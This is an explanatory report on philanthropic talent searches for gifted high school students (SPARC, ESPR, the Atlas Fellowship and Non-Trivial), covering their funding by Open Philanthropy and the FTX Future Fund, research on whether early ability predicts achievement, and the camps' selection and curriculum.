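# Philanthropic talent searches for high school students: SPARC, ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship

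## What are these programs, and who ran and paid for them?

Since 2012 a handful of small organizations have run free programs for high school students of exceptional ability, mostly in mathematics. The oldest is the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a residential camp in California. A counterpart, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), followed in 2016. The Atlas Fellowship, which added large scholarships, began in 2022 and closed the next year. Non-Trivial also began in 2022 and is entirely online. Each is a talent search, meaning an effort to find unusually able young people and give them money, teaching or contacts. These young people are not necessarily poor or overlooked. Many of SPARC's students had already done well in olympiads, the national and international school competitions in mathematics and science.

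The founders came largely from two overlapping communities, and the programs' largest early donors shared many of those communities' concerns.

### The communities

The rationality community is the network around the website LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an adult education nonprofit. The community's members try to reason better by noticing their own biases and giving honest numerical estimates of their uncertainty. Many also worry about advanced AI. CFAR, formerly named the "Feynman Foundation" on paper, took its present name in July 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The first SPARC took place the following month.

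Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some followers "earn to give", taking well-paid jobs in order to donate the income. Others look for work that does good directly. 80,000 Hours, an EA organization, advises people on that choice.

Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If the people who could live in later centuries matter as much as those alive today, a catastrophe that cuts the future short does far more harm than the immediate deaths alone. AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes such a catastrophe, is one of the dangers longtermists discuss most, though people can worry about it without being longtermists. AI safety is the work meant to prevent such a catastrophe. Part of that work is AI alignment, which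 means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend them to have.

SPARC's key people in 2016 included Anna Salamon, CFAR's executive director, and Andrew Critch, who had cofounded CFAR and held a research post at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy recommended most of the large grants to these programs. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Good Ventures has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy therefore investigated projects and recommended grants,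 which Good Ventures usually paid for.

For this reason, the same grant can appear on both organizations' websites. Both list the $5 million that went to the Atlas Fellowship in 2022, in nearly the same words. Open Philanthropy lists it under work to grow the community of people reducing "global catastrophic risks", while Good Ventures describes the community as working to "improve the long-run future". Both phrases refer to the budget line for capacity building, which means grants intended to increase the number and skill of the people working on a problem.

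Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organization worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures. By 2025 it was also raising and directing money from other donors, and outsiders still thought it and Good Ventures were the same organization. The partnership with Good Ventures continues. Grants made before the name change, including those to the youth programs from 2016 on, were made as Open Philanthropy.

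The second large funder was the FTX Future Fund, which launched in late February 2022 to pay for projects that would improve "humanity's long-term prospects" and planned to distribute at least $100 million in its first year (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out at 20 to earn money to give away and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $5 million for Atlas and $1 million to launch Non-Trivial (FTX Future Fund, 2022). In November FTX collapsed, and the fund's whole team resigned in an open letter (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

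Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, had earlier been a program officer at the other funder, Open Philanthropy. In that role, he interviewed SPARC's staff before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the camp.

### The programs

**SPARC.** Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, two doctoral students who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, organized the early camps with CFAR. Critch, in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, described the intended students as having "top national rankings" in mathematics competitions. The first camp lasted eight days and the second almost two weeks. For years volunteers ran the camp on a small budget, about $90,000 in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*. CFAR was its fiscal sponsor, lending the camp its legal status as a charity and handling its money. Before Open Philanthropy's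 first grant in 2016, SPARC was funded by corporate donations and about $30,000 a year from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research. SPARC is now a registered nonprofit itself. The 2026 camp took about 30 students for ten days at California State University, East Bay. Its director is Yan Zhang, a mathematics professor who taught at the camp in 2013.

**ESPR** began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, a camp affiliated with SPARC, and took its present name when it moved to the United Kingdom the next year. Jan Kulveit became director in 2019, and a new legal entity in Prague took over operations. More funding from 2022 on allowed the team to run several camps a year in Europe and Asia, and in 2023 it put them all under one brand, FABRIC, according to the *FAQs* of PAIR (the Program on AI and Reasoning), one of the sister camps. PAIR accepts students up to the age of 21 and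 has more technical content than ESPR. ESPR takes about 30 students aged 16 to 19 for ten days at a country house in Somerset, England. FABRIC's camps have almost 400 alumni in total, according to ESPR's *FAQ*.

**The Atlas Fellowship.** Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder announced Atlas on LessWrong in April 2022. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19, from anywhere in the world, a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer program. That year 111 Fellows from 18 countries came to Berkeley, California, in five 11-day sessions. In 2023 the scholarship fell to $10,000 and the minimum age to 13. Finalists, who narrowly missed a place, received $1,000 and a book. The program ended after two years. Vollmer announced the closure in Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) and gave changed funding as one of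 his reasons.

**Non-Trivial.** Peter McIntyre, who had set up the advising service and job board at 80,000 Hours, founded this program to reach students before they choose what to study at university. Students work from home, rather than at a camp, on a research, policy or business project meant to help with a large problem. The program gives them a mentor, worksheets, guest speakers and a chat server with other participants. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* describes the first fellowship, which ran for eight weeks, paid each student $500 and offered up to $30,000 in prizes for the best projects. He announced it for students aged 14 to 20 worldwide, though he also wrote that the cohort would be full of teenagers in the European Union and the United Kingdom. In 2024 more than 10,000 people applied, 132 finished the fellowship, and another 420 finalists completed a lesser program. More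 recently, students have started with a four-week course in basic research skills that leads into the eight-week fellowship.

The projects Non-Trivial has published include a forecasting model for dengue fever, a method for detecting plant diseases and a way to analyze the gait of Alzheimer's patients. Others deal with epidemics, or with the loss of sunlight after a disaster such as a large volcanic eruption, subjects closer to the interests of longtermist funders.

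| | SPARC | ESPR | Atlas Fellowship | Non-Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | 2012 | 2016, as EuroSPARC | 2022; closed 2023 | 2022 |
| **Format** | Residential camp, 10 days to two weeks, about 30 students | Residential camp, 10 days, about 30 students | Scholarship and 11-day residential program, about 100 students a year planned | Online fellowship, 8 weeks |
| **Ages** | High school students | 16–19 | 14–19 in 2022, 13–19 in 2023 | 14–20, more recently 14–19 |
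| **Organizer** | Volunteers with CFAR; now its own nonprofit | EuroSPARC team; now FABRIC, Prague | Atlas's founders and staff | Peter McIntyre and staff |
| **Earlier funders** | Companies, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, FTX Future Fund | FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy |
| **Funders now** | Mainly sponsors in quantitative finance | Carina Initiatives | None | Two-year exit grant from Good Ventures, awarded April 2025 |

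The last entry in the table is an exit grant, a final payment that gives an organization time to adjust to losing a funder. By 2026 the original donors had largely stopped funding these programs. In *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, SPARC's organizers reported $120,000 from "quant sponsors" and said they would rather not depend on those sponsors alone.

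### How they differ from other mathematics camps

Unlike ordinary camps for gifted mathematicians, SPARC and ESPR teach reasoning as a subject in its own right, alongside some mathematics. SPARC has classes in topology and type theory, and ESPR in information theory and cryptography. In *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, Critch explained why the camps teach reasoning. He argued that many mathematically talented young people never apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the world at large.

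The remedy was to teach tools that carry over to other problems. *Things SPARC*, by the olympiad contestant and coach Evan Chen, lists what he learned at the camp, including Bayes' theorem, which gives how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, and expected value, which weighs each possible outcome of a choice by its probability. He also learned to tell 90% confidence from 70%. Someone who does this well is right about nine times in ten when claiming to be 90% sure. Statistics courses cover much of the same material, but Chen was writing about using it to decide whether to try a new activity or take an unconventional path through school.

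AI risk is the second difference, though the time spent on it has varied a good deal between programs. In its plan for a 2015 Future of Life Institute grant, SPARC promised many classes on AI and related technical subjects and two on AI's effects on society. Its 2026 curriculum includes "AI literacy (more safety oriented)", and some of the teachers have worked at organizations that train AI safety researchers. In its second year, Atlas offered electives on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work), climate change, game theory and "fun math puzzles", according to *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. ESPR lists AI as one of its topics, along with others such as communication skills and judgment under uncertainty. Non-Trivial lets students choose which problem to work on.

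Like many foundations, Open Philanthropy wanted to support gifted children for their own sake and for the sake of science in general. But it was "especially interested" in the chance that SPARC would make students more aware of effective altruism and AI risk, and it described Atlas as a way of helping students toward "highly impactful careers".

### Is "recruitment" a fair word?

People disagree about this, and the programs' own documents contain evidence for both sides. The 2015 plan listed choosing a "high-positive-impact career path" as a camp subject, with AI safety research as "a primary consideration". A former student wrote on LessWrong, in *SPARC applications are now live*, that people around CFAR had started the camp "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA". Critch's fundraising appeal cited alumni who had joined effective altruism groups at Harvard and MIT as a sign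 that the camp was working.

Yet the same former student added that SPARC's focus had since broadened, and recommended it mainly as a place to meet like-minded peers. ESPR describes itself as a camp about "how to work things out and make good decisions". Atlas hoped its Fellows would discover important problems that its staff had not thought of. In 2024, Non-Trivial reviewed whether its students were forming their own views, particularly about effective altruism. It then rewrote its worksheets, added criticism of the movement to the curriculum and stopped favoring particular causes when judging projects for prizes.

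"Recruitment" describes the main funders' aims better than it describes a day at one of the camps, where a student might learn some probability in the morning and spend the evening at improv or board games. It also describes SPARC's first years better than the programs that survive in 2026, because most of their current backers are not the donors who wrote down those aims.

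## Why did funders look for future AI safety workers among gifted teenagers?

Open Philanthropy explained its grants in public write-ups, some only three sentences long. No single write-up contains the whole case for these programs, but together they imply a theory of change, which is an account of how a funder expects its money to produce the result it wants. This theory has five steps, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

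1. A small number of people produce much of a field's progress. The premise is that this holds for AI safety as it does for mathematics, so that one exceptional researcher is worth many competent ones.
2. Tests and competitions can identify many of these people by about age 15. This requires differences among very able teenagers to go on mattering for decades. If everyone in the top 1% did equally well later, there would be little point in searching for the top few hundred.
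3. Teenagers have not yet chosen a career. Here the premise is that an outsider can change their direction at that age, and that the change will survive university and a first job.
4. Few other people offer them these ideas. A camp adds little if the same students would have heard about AI risk at university two years later.
5. One changed career can repay many places at a camp. For that, the new career has to be worth much more than the one the student gave up, and the work must still need doing when the student is ready to start.

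The claim about repayment rests on expected value, which a hypothetical price can illustrate. If a funder valued one more first-rate AI safety researcher at $1 million, Open Philanthropy's first SPARC grant of $304,000 would break even with about a 30% chance of producing one. If the grant supported 60 students over two summers, each would need only about a 1 in 200 chance of becoming such a researcher because of the camp. A funder who accepts numbers like these could think the grant was good even if nearly every student went into something else. The argument is also hard to refute, because nobody could distinguish a rate of 1 in 200 from zero by following 60 students.

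The summary of SPARC's 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, which Open Philanthropy reproduced in a 2016 write-up, argued that the next generation of AI researchers should consist of "thoughtful, intelligent, safety-conscious individuals". On that view, a student who becomes an ordinary AI researcher and takes safety seriously is a success, even if they never work in AI safety.

### Do early scores predict later achievement?

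The longest-running evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which researchers began in 1971 and planned to continue for 50 years. It covers more than 5,000 people in five cohorts, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Four of the cohorts entered through a talent search in seventh grade, when the children took the SAT, a college entrance test for students several years older. Researchers chose such a hard test to distinguish a child in the top 1% from one in the top 0.01%, since both would score close to the maximum on a test for their own age.

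*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. The group had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles.

Those figures far exceed what one would expect from a random group of Americans. Differences in ability within the top 1% also matter, as a talent search for the very ablest requires. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants into four groups by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, people in the highest group were much more likely than those in the lowest to hold a doctorate or a patent, or to have published research. The study found no level above which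 greater ability stopped predicting greater achievement.

Some SMPY participants had scores that only about 1 in 10,000 children reach. *Who Rises to the Top?* followed 320 of them to age 38. Lubinski and Benbow present their record alongside that of 259 similar children from a talent search at Duke University.

| Outcome | SMPY | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 22.5% | 16.3% |
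| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |

These predictions are very good, since fewer than 2% of the general population earn a doctorate. But a funder looking for researchers might still be discouraged that more than half of these people never earned a doctorate and over nine in ten did not become tenured professors at research universities. One SMPY participant produced 500 musical productions, and someone in the Duke group made more than $100,000 a year at poker. A program that selects on ability alone will admit many people who want careers outside research.

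Olympiads are closer to what SPARC used. Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where they work alone on six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people whose last IMO fell between 1981 and 2000, using a database of mathematics doctorates and records of publications and citations up to 2015. They then estimated how much each measure of later achievement rose with IMO score, allowing for differences between countries and years.

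The average contestant scored 16. Each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones. About 22% of the contestants earned a mathematics doctorate, which is a high share.

The differences are larger at the very top. An IMO gold medalist was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. The gap in ordinary publications was much smaller. This is the best support in these studies for the idea that a few exceptional people matter out of proportion to their number, but the Fields Medal comparison rests on very few cases, since only 0.2% of the contestants, or roughly nine people, ever won one. The prize's age limit of 40 may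 also favor people who excel early.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) looked at five science olympiads and 126 scientific awards. Olympiad medalists made up 5% of the people who won those awards between 2010 and 2023. Roughly one IMO gold medalist in 50 had won one of the awards, about 40 times the rate among MIT undergraduates. It found only one award winner among chemistry olympiad medalists and none among biology olympiad medalists.

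So a talent for competitions predicts success in some sciences much better than in others, and none of these studies measured success in AI safety. IMO contestants won 11 of the awards outside mathematics, which is some reason for optimism. But Agarwal and Gaule point out that an olympiad problem has a known solution and a time limit, while research also involves forming concepts and deciding what to test. A young field probably needs more of that work than an old one.

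### Can a summer program change a career?

A high score at 13 or a gold medal at 18 helps a funder predict who will do outstanding work, but those people would presumably have done much of it even if no one had gone looking for them. Neither SMPY nor the IMO data can show that a camp changes a career, because neither compares similar students who did and did not attend one.

SMPY gives some reason to doubt that gifted teenagers are undecided. The children's test scores and answers to a values questionnaire, both collected at 13, each helped predict whether their degrees ten years later would be in the humanities, science and technology, or another field. Lubinski and Benbow report that the same measures still predicted occupations after 20 years and the kind of eminence people achieved after 35 years.

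These categories are broad, though. A 13-year-old who is plainly headed for mathematics or computer science could still end up in topology, at a trading firm or in AI safety, and the funders needed to affect only that narrower choice. The tests also leave most of the variation in people's later work unexplained. In one group of 563 people, 160 had published scholarly work or secured a patent by age 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the kind of work they produced, and adding a test of spatial ability raised the figure to 18%. Other influences, possibly including a summer camp, could account for some of the rest.

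There is some evidence that teaching has lasting effects on students this able. Lubinski and Benbow review two 25-year studies in which precocious students who had more accelerated education later produced more creative work, such as scientific publications, than intellectual peers who had less. They call the total amount of such experience the "educational dose". But students who seek out advanced classes may be more motivated from the start than others with the same test scores. A camp of ten days or two weeks is also a small dose compared with years of accelerated classes.

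A randomized trial avoids the problem of keenness because chance decides who gets a place. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, ran a trial of three free programs at an elite technical university in the northeastern United States. The applicants were high-achieving students already interested in science and technology, many from groups underrepresented in those fields. In 2014, 2015 and 2016, the researchers randomly assigned them to a six-week residential program, a one-week residential program, a six-month online program or a control group. The odds depended partly on how program staff had scored the applicants.

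Six years after high school, 52% of the control group had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 64% of students offered a place in either the one-week or the six-week residential program. The figure for the online program was 55%, and its difference from the control group could be due to chance. One week on campus therefore did about as well as six, which is encouraging for people who run short camps.

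Cohodes and colleagues attribute most of the effect to better college applications: the students learned how admissions worked, aimed higher and enrolled at stronger colleges with higher graduation rates. This is less encouraging for SPARC, because its typical student, with a high national ranking in mathematics, had much less to gain from that kind of help. The trial also measured whether students stayed on a path they had already picked, while Open Philanthropy hoped that some students would take up one they might never have heard of.

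Olympiad contestants who just reach the cutoff for a medal are nearly identical in ability to those who just miss it, so any later difference between them should come from the medal itself. Agarwal and colleagues note that the 2020 study compared these groups and found that a better medal did not make people more likely to pursue a doctorate. Recognition alone seems to have done little to keep people in mathematics. Camps also offer friends, teachers and new ideas, so the result doesn't settle whether camps work.

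Circumstances after the contest seem to matter more. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule could not determine how much of this was due to weaker universities, lack of money or different interests. They suggested fellowships and active recruiting by top universities as possible remedies. Their finding supports scholarships in poor countries more than it supports a camp in California whose students came largely from the top of American competitions. Atlas fit the finding better because it took applicants from anywhere and gave them money for their education.

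These studies include no comparable research on whether the students would have encountered the ideas anyway. Critch cited as a sign of success the SPARC alumni who joined effective altruism groups at Harvard and MIT, but other students there could find those groups without having been to a camp. The camp may have been the reason the alumni joined, or it may only have introduced them to effective altruism a couple of years early. Distinguishing these possibilities requires estimating the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program, and the little evidence on the programs' own alumni addresses that only indirectly.

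Even when a future mathematician really does move into AI safety, the net gain is only the difference in value between the two careers, and mathematics loses a valuable researcher if Agarwal and Gaule are right about how much talent matters to the field. The gain also comes late. Of the IMO contestants who earned a mathematics doctorate, 90% had done so within 13 years of their last contest. A student who attended SPARC in 2016 and took that long would finish in 2029. The money made sense as AI safety spending only if the field would still have important work for new researchers by then, or if students could contribute well before finishing a doctorate.

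### The grants and the reasons for them

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to SPARC, of $304,000, in May 2016. The first goal on its list was to free the time of volunteers such as Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who were handling the logistics themselves. Open Philanthropy believed that several of the people doing this had other important work, so some of the benefit it expected did not depend on the students. Much of the money was for alumni events, travel, unexpected costs and half the salary of a logistics manager.

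Open Philanthropy said SPARC's effect was "difficult for us to assess" because the camp was young and its students were still in high school. It relied instead on its high opinion of several instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the evident talent of the students. It reasoned that a stronger SPARC could increase interest in effective altruism among "some of the most mathematically talented young people in the US", and therefore interest in the causes that Open Philanthropy was likely to fund.

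The funder's main reservation was about the management of CFAR, which would employ and manage the new staff member. The funder's five follow-up questions were about the logistics manager, the time saved, what SPARC could now accomplish, and corporate fundraising, but not about what the students went on to do.

Open Philanthropy was more explicit about recruiting when it explained a second grant that year. *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes $1,035,000 for CFAR, including $120,000 for the pilot of EuroSPARC, which had 10 instructors and roughly 20 students. Most of the rest was for CFAR's workshops and for improving the organization. CFAR wanted to expand the "talent pipeline" for work on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy thought CFAR had already had some success. Open Philanthropy's best example was a 2015 summer program for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute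 (MIRI), which appeared to have recruited researchers for the institute. But by the time the write-up appeared, Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate" of those recruits' value.

That revision shows a weakness in the theory of change, which is that even if a program moves people into a field, the funder may later decide that the places they moved to were less useful than it had thought.

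Open Philanthropy described two other risks in the same write-up. It judged CFAR's management and operations below its usual standard for grantees and had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years. It also worried that CFAR would mainly attract people without a background in AI or machine learning, when the field needed more people with one. The plans for judging EuroSPARC were again short-term: whether it attracted a good group, whether the students enjoyed it, and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had gone well.

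The table lists the grants to the three residential programs. All but one came from Open Philanthropy, and the other came from the FTX Future Fund.

| Program | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPARC** | May 2016 | $304,000 over two years | Broaden very able students' horizons; awareness of effective altruism and AI risk |
| | 2018 | $560,000 over two years | The same, without the mention of AI risk |
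| | 2022 | $700,000 over two years | Support for the camp |
| **ESPR** | 2016 | $120,000 | Pilot, as EuroSPARC |
| | May 2017 | $340,000 over two years | Orient students to "problems that we believe to be high impact" |
| | Later | $510,000 over two years | General support |
| | Later | $4,715,000 | General support; alumni residency in London |
| **Atlas** | March 2022 | $5 million | Summer program and scholarships; "highly impactful careers" |
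| | 2022 | $5 million (FTX Future Fund) | Summer program and scholarships |
| | December 2022 | $1.8 million | General support; research on large-scale talent search |
| | April 2023 | $2 million | General support; developing large-scale talent search |

Open Philanthropy's share was about $16 million, more than half of it for Atlas.

The stated reasons became vaguer after 2016. Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-up on SPARC mentioned both AI risk and effective altruism. Its 2017 write-up on ESPR mentioned neither, only problems that Open Philanthropy considered "high impact". The 2018 write-up repeated the 2016 sentence about effective altruism almost word for word but left out AI. However, it referred readers to the 2016 page for the reasons behind the grant, so AI may have been left out only for brevity.

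Funders also changed how they described the cause. Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017) lists ESPR's first full grant under work to grow "the effective altruism community". By the time of the $510,000 grant, ESPR was independent of CFAR, and Open Philanthropy described the community as "focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", meaning work against threats of worldwide disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or advanced AI. In March 2022, Good Ventures used longtermist wording for Atlas.

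The change in labels is thin evidence that the funders retreated from effective altruism toward catastrophic risk, or that they wanted something different from the students. One grant can have two labels, as the first grant to Atlas did. Open Philanthropy listed the $4,715,000 grant for ESPR under catastrophic risk, while Good Ventures, in an otherwise identical text, listed it under "growing and empowering the EA community". The 2016 SPARC grant also later appeared on Open Philanthropy's website under catastrophic risks, although the accompanying text calls it one of a few grants to effective altruist organizations. Most likely, the budget line was renamed and the older pages were updated to match at different times.

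"Effective altruism" would be a more informative label for a parent or student than "highly impactful careers", because it names a movement they can look up and decide whether to join. "Highly impactful careers" could describe almost any ambitious program for teenagers, and a reader would have to know the funder well to guess that AI risk was one of its high priorities.

The growth in scale is clearer. SPARC and ESPR were small camps that Open Philanthropy helped keep running and expand. The $4,715,000 for ESPR was nearly fourteen times the 2017 grant, and it came with a wider age range, 16 to 20, and the London residency for alumni. Atlas was large from the start. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement.

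Talent searches suited the Future Fund, which had more money than obvious places to spend it. In its launch announcement, it wrote that it could in principle spend up to $1 billion in 2022 and was "particularly keen to launch massively scalable projects". A talent search is easier to scale than most research because the organizers can accept more applicants, add sessions and give more scholarships. By June the fund had put $10 million into its "Empowering Exceptional People" category, half as much as it had spent on artificial intelligence.

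Open Philanthropy came to value Atlas partly for what it might teach other funders. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship's work as a summer program, an online community and "applied research for developing large-scale talent search and scholarship programs". It described the April 2023 grant similarly, again giving impactful careers as the aim. Atlas closed later that year. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) lists a $180,000 exit grant to SPARC in August 2024.

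## How do SPARC and ESPR choose students, and what do they teach?

SPARC began as a version of CFAR's adult workshops adapted for teenagers. Critch's *Rationality as a social movement* traces CFAR partly to a 2011 workshop on "rationality and social effectiveness", which MIRI sponsored when it was called the Singularity Institute. In 2012 CFAR ran three workshops for adults and one for high school students. That summer's announcement for adults, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, promised five hours of sessions a day, mostly exercises. The techniques included Bayes' theorem and Fermi calculations, which are rough estimates built from simple guesses. SPARC and ESPR still teach Bayes' theorem, and SPARC holds an estimation contest called the Fermithon.

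After the first camp, Critch wrote down what the organizers wanted to keep teaching. They wanted students to know enough mathematics to judge large decisions, such as whether a public policy works or a charity is efficient, and to notice cognitive biases (systematic errors in reasoning) when choosing a career or a project. They also wanted students to develop good work habits, learn from conversations, and be comfortable talking to strangers, so that they could join teams working on important problems.

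CFAR helped organize SPARC and supplied some teachers, but volunteers from outside CFAR did much of the work. In 2016 Anna Salamon was the only one of SPARC's five key people paid for the work, and Open Philanthropy understood that she spent little more time on it than the others. SPARC still relied on CFAR's legal status in August 2022, when Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* recorded a grant to CFAR on the camp's behalf. By August 2024 SPARC could receive money itself, and Open Philanthropy made its exit grant directly to the camp.

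The European camp began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot. The next year's camp, the first called ESPR, ran for two weeks and planned for about 40 students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*. ESPR soon became independent of CFAR, while SPARC took longer to leave. ESPR's organizers have worked from Prague since 2019.

Their nonprofit, FABRIC, has also run camps in Taiwan. With SPARC, it has run WARP, a traveling camp that alternates between Europe and the United States. FABRIC lists four camps for 2024, three for 2025 and two for 2026. The 2026 camps are ESPR and PAIR, the camp on AI and reasoning that began in 2023 as an experimental variant of ESPR.

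### Choosing the students

SPARC asks for no grades, test scores or recommendation letters, according to Borderless' *SPARC*, a listing for prospective applicants. Students fill in a written application, and some also have a short interview. They can mention awards, projects or anything else they are proud of. The camp looks for people who are curious, self-reflective or good at simplifying hard problems. Students anywhere in the world can apply if they are in high school or have not finished their first year of university, though SPARC usually takes those in 11th grade or above. For the 2026 camp, applications closed on January 24 and decisions were due by April 15.

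Davey (2018) wrote in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* that most SPARC students had won mathematics or computing olympiads. In 2026, three of about 30 had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad, SPARC's organizers reported on Manifund. The two figures aren't comparable, because far more students win a national prize than go to the IMO. SPARC has also deliberately admitted some strong writers and "original thinkers". Yan Zhang, the director, told Davey that they bring something the olympiad students lack.

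FABRIC uses one application form for ESPR and PAIR, and its process has more stages. According to FABRIC's *Application process 2026*, applicants first complete a task and answer a few open-ended questions. FABRIC advises them to spend no more than two hours on this stage. A fraction go on to a second set of tasks, which takes about two more hours. Those who do well have an online interview about themselves, their interests and the camp. The guide doesn't include the questions or an acceptance rate, but FABRIC warned applicants in it that the bar was "somewhat higher" than before.

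Applicants may use a language model if they say which one and how they used it. FABRIC discourages this because it thinks the models won't give interesting answers, and it would rather read answers in a student's own voice.

Students can apply to both camps but attend only one. PAIR may set a higher bar for applicants who are 16 or 21, the ends of its age range, because it wants a balance of skills and experience. It also expects applicants to know some programming, such as how to write a binary search from scratch (finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding the half that cannot contain it). PAIR tells applicants who can't yet program that a motivated person can learn enough within days.

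In *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, Owen Shen, who attended EuroSPARC and then interviewed applicants for the 2017 camp, doubted how well the selection process worked. He and his colleagues had bet on which students would contribute most, with mixed results. He suspected that the 20th best candidate differed little from the 50th, and that much of the selection had already happened through ESPR's choice of where to advertise. He still thought that they rarely turned away anyone good in interviews, but this claim is weaker than the rest of his account because he never saw the rejected applicants at a camp.

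Shen also came to think that ESPR should give more weight to attitude and less to technical ability. He judged students' gains by their interest in rationality and effective altruism, and most of those who seemed to gain the most had known the ideas before they arrived. Choosing more students like them would make a camp look more successful even if it hadn't changed them.

### A day at camp

Zhang explained the curriculum to Davey by asking what additional knowledge would help a student most. For students who have already won olympiads, he said, the answer is usually not more mathematics. He and several other instructors had been such students, and they built classes around what they had lacked, including social skills and the ability to argue productively.

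The table compares the average day in SPARC's *Student life* with an example day that ESPR has published.

| | SPARC | ESPR |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Breakfast and "morning meta" | Breakfast and "morning meta", for comments and reflection on the day before |
| **Morning** | Three seminars | Bayes; "What's stopping you"; "Defense against the dark arts" |
| **Afternoon** | Electives, activities, free time | "Boggle walk"; "Statistical street fighting"; student-led activities; free time |
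| **Evening** | Guest speaker | Two-minute "lightning talks", stargazing, "Midnight Mathematics" |

SPARC's classes have six to eight students and are mostly discussions. Two rest days have only outings and activities, such as board games and improv.

Several of the classes have no equivalent in school. "What's stopping you" covers why talented people rarely set ambitious goals and carry them out, and gives students ways to look for the obstacle in their own lives. "Defense against the dark arts" is about persuasion that bypasses reason, such as a car salesperson's claim that an offer ends today. On a Boggle walk, students look for things they have never thought about, such as what discolored a wall or how people learned to mass-produce chairs. SPARC teaches a similar habit called "noticing". Statistical street fighting, which both camps offer, is about how people mislead with accurate numbers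 and how to catch them with basic arithmetic.

### Three exercises with numbers

The examples here are illustrations of the methods, with invented figures, and do not come from the camps' own worksheets.

A Fermi estimate breaks an unfamiliar quantity into parts that are easier to guess. For example, we can estimate how many hairdressers work in London from its population of about 9 million. If an average resident has between 3 and 12 haircuts a year, a sensible single guess is 6, which is double the low figure and half the high one. This is the geometric mean (the square root of 3 × 12), which suits guesses that are likely to be wrong by a multiple rather than by a fixed amount. Londoners then need 54 million haircuts a year. A hairdresser might do between 4 and 16 a day, so the same method gives 8 a day, or 1,840 over 230 working days a year. Dividing 54 million by 1,840 gives about 29,000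 hairdressers.

The next step is to decide how far to trust the answer. If both uncertain guesses are off by a factor of 2 in the worst direction, the answer is off by a factor of 4, and the true number could be anywhere from 7,000 to 117,000. But independent errors often partly cancel. Suppose a student is 80% sure that each guess is within a factor of 2, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The student can then be 80% sure that the answer is within a factor of 2 to the power √2, or about 2.7, which gives a range of 11,000 to 78,000.

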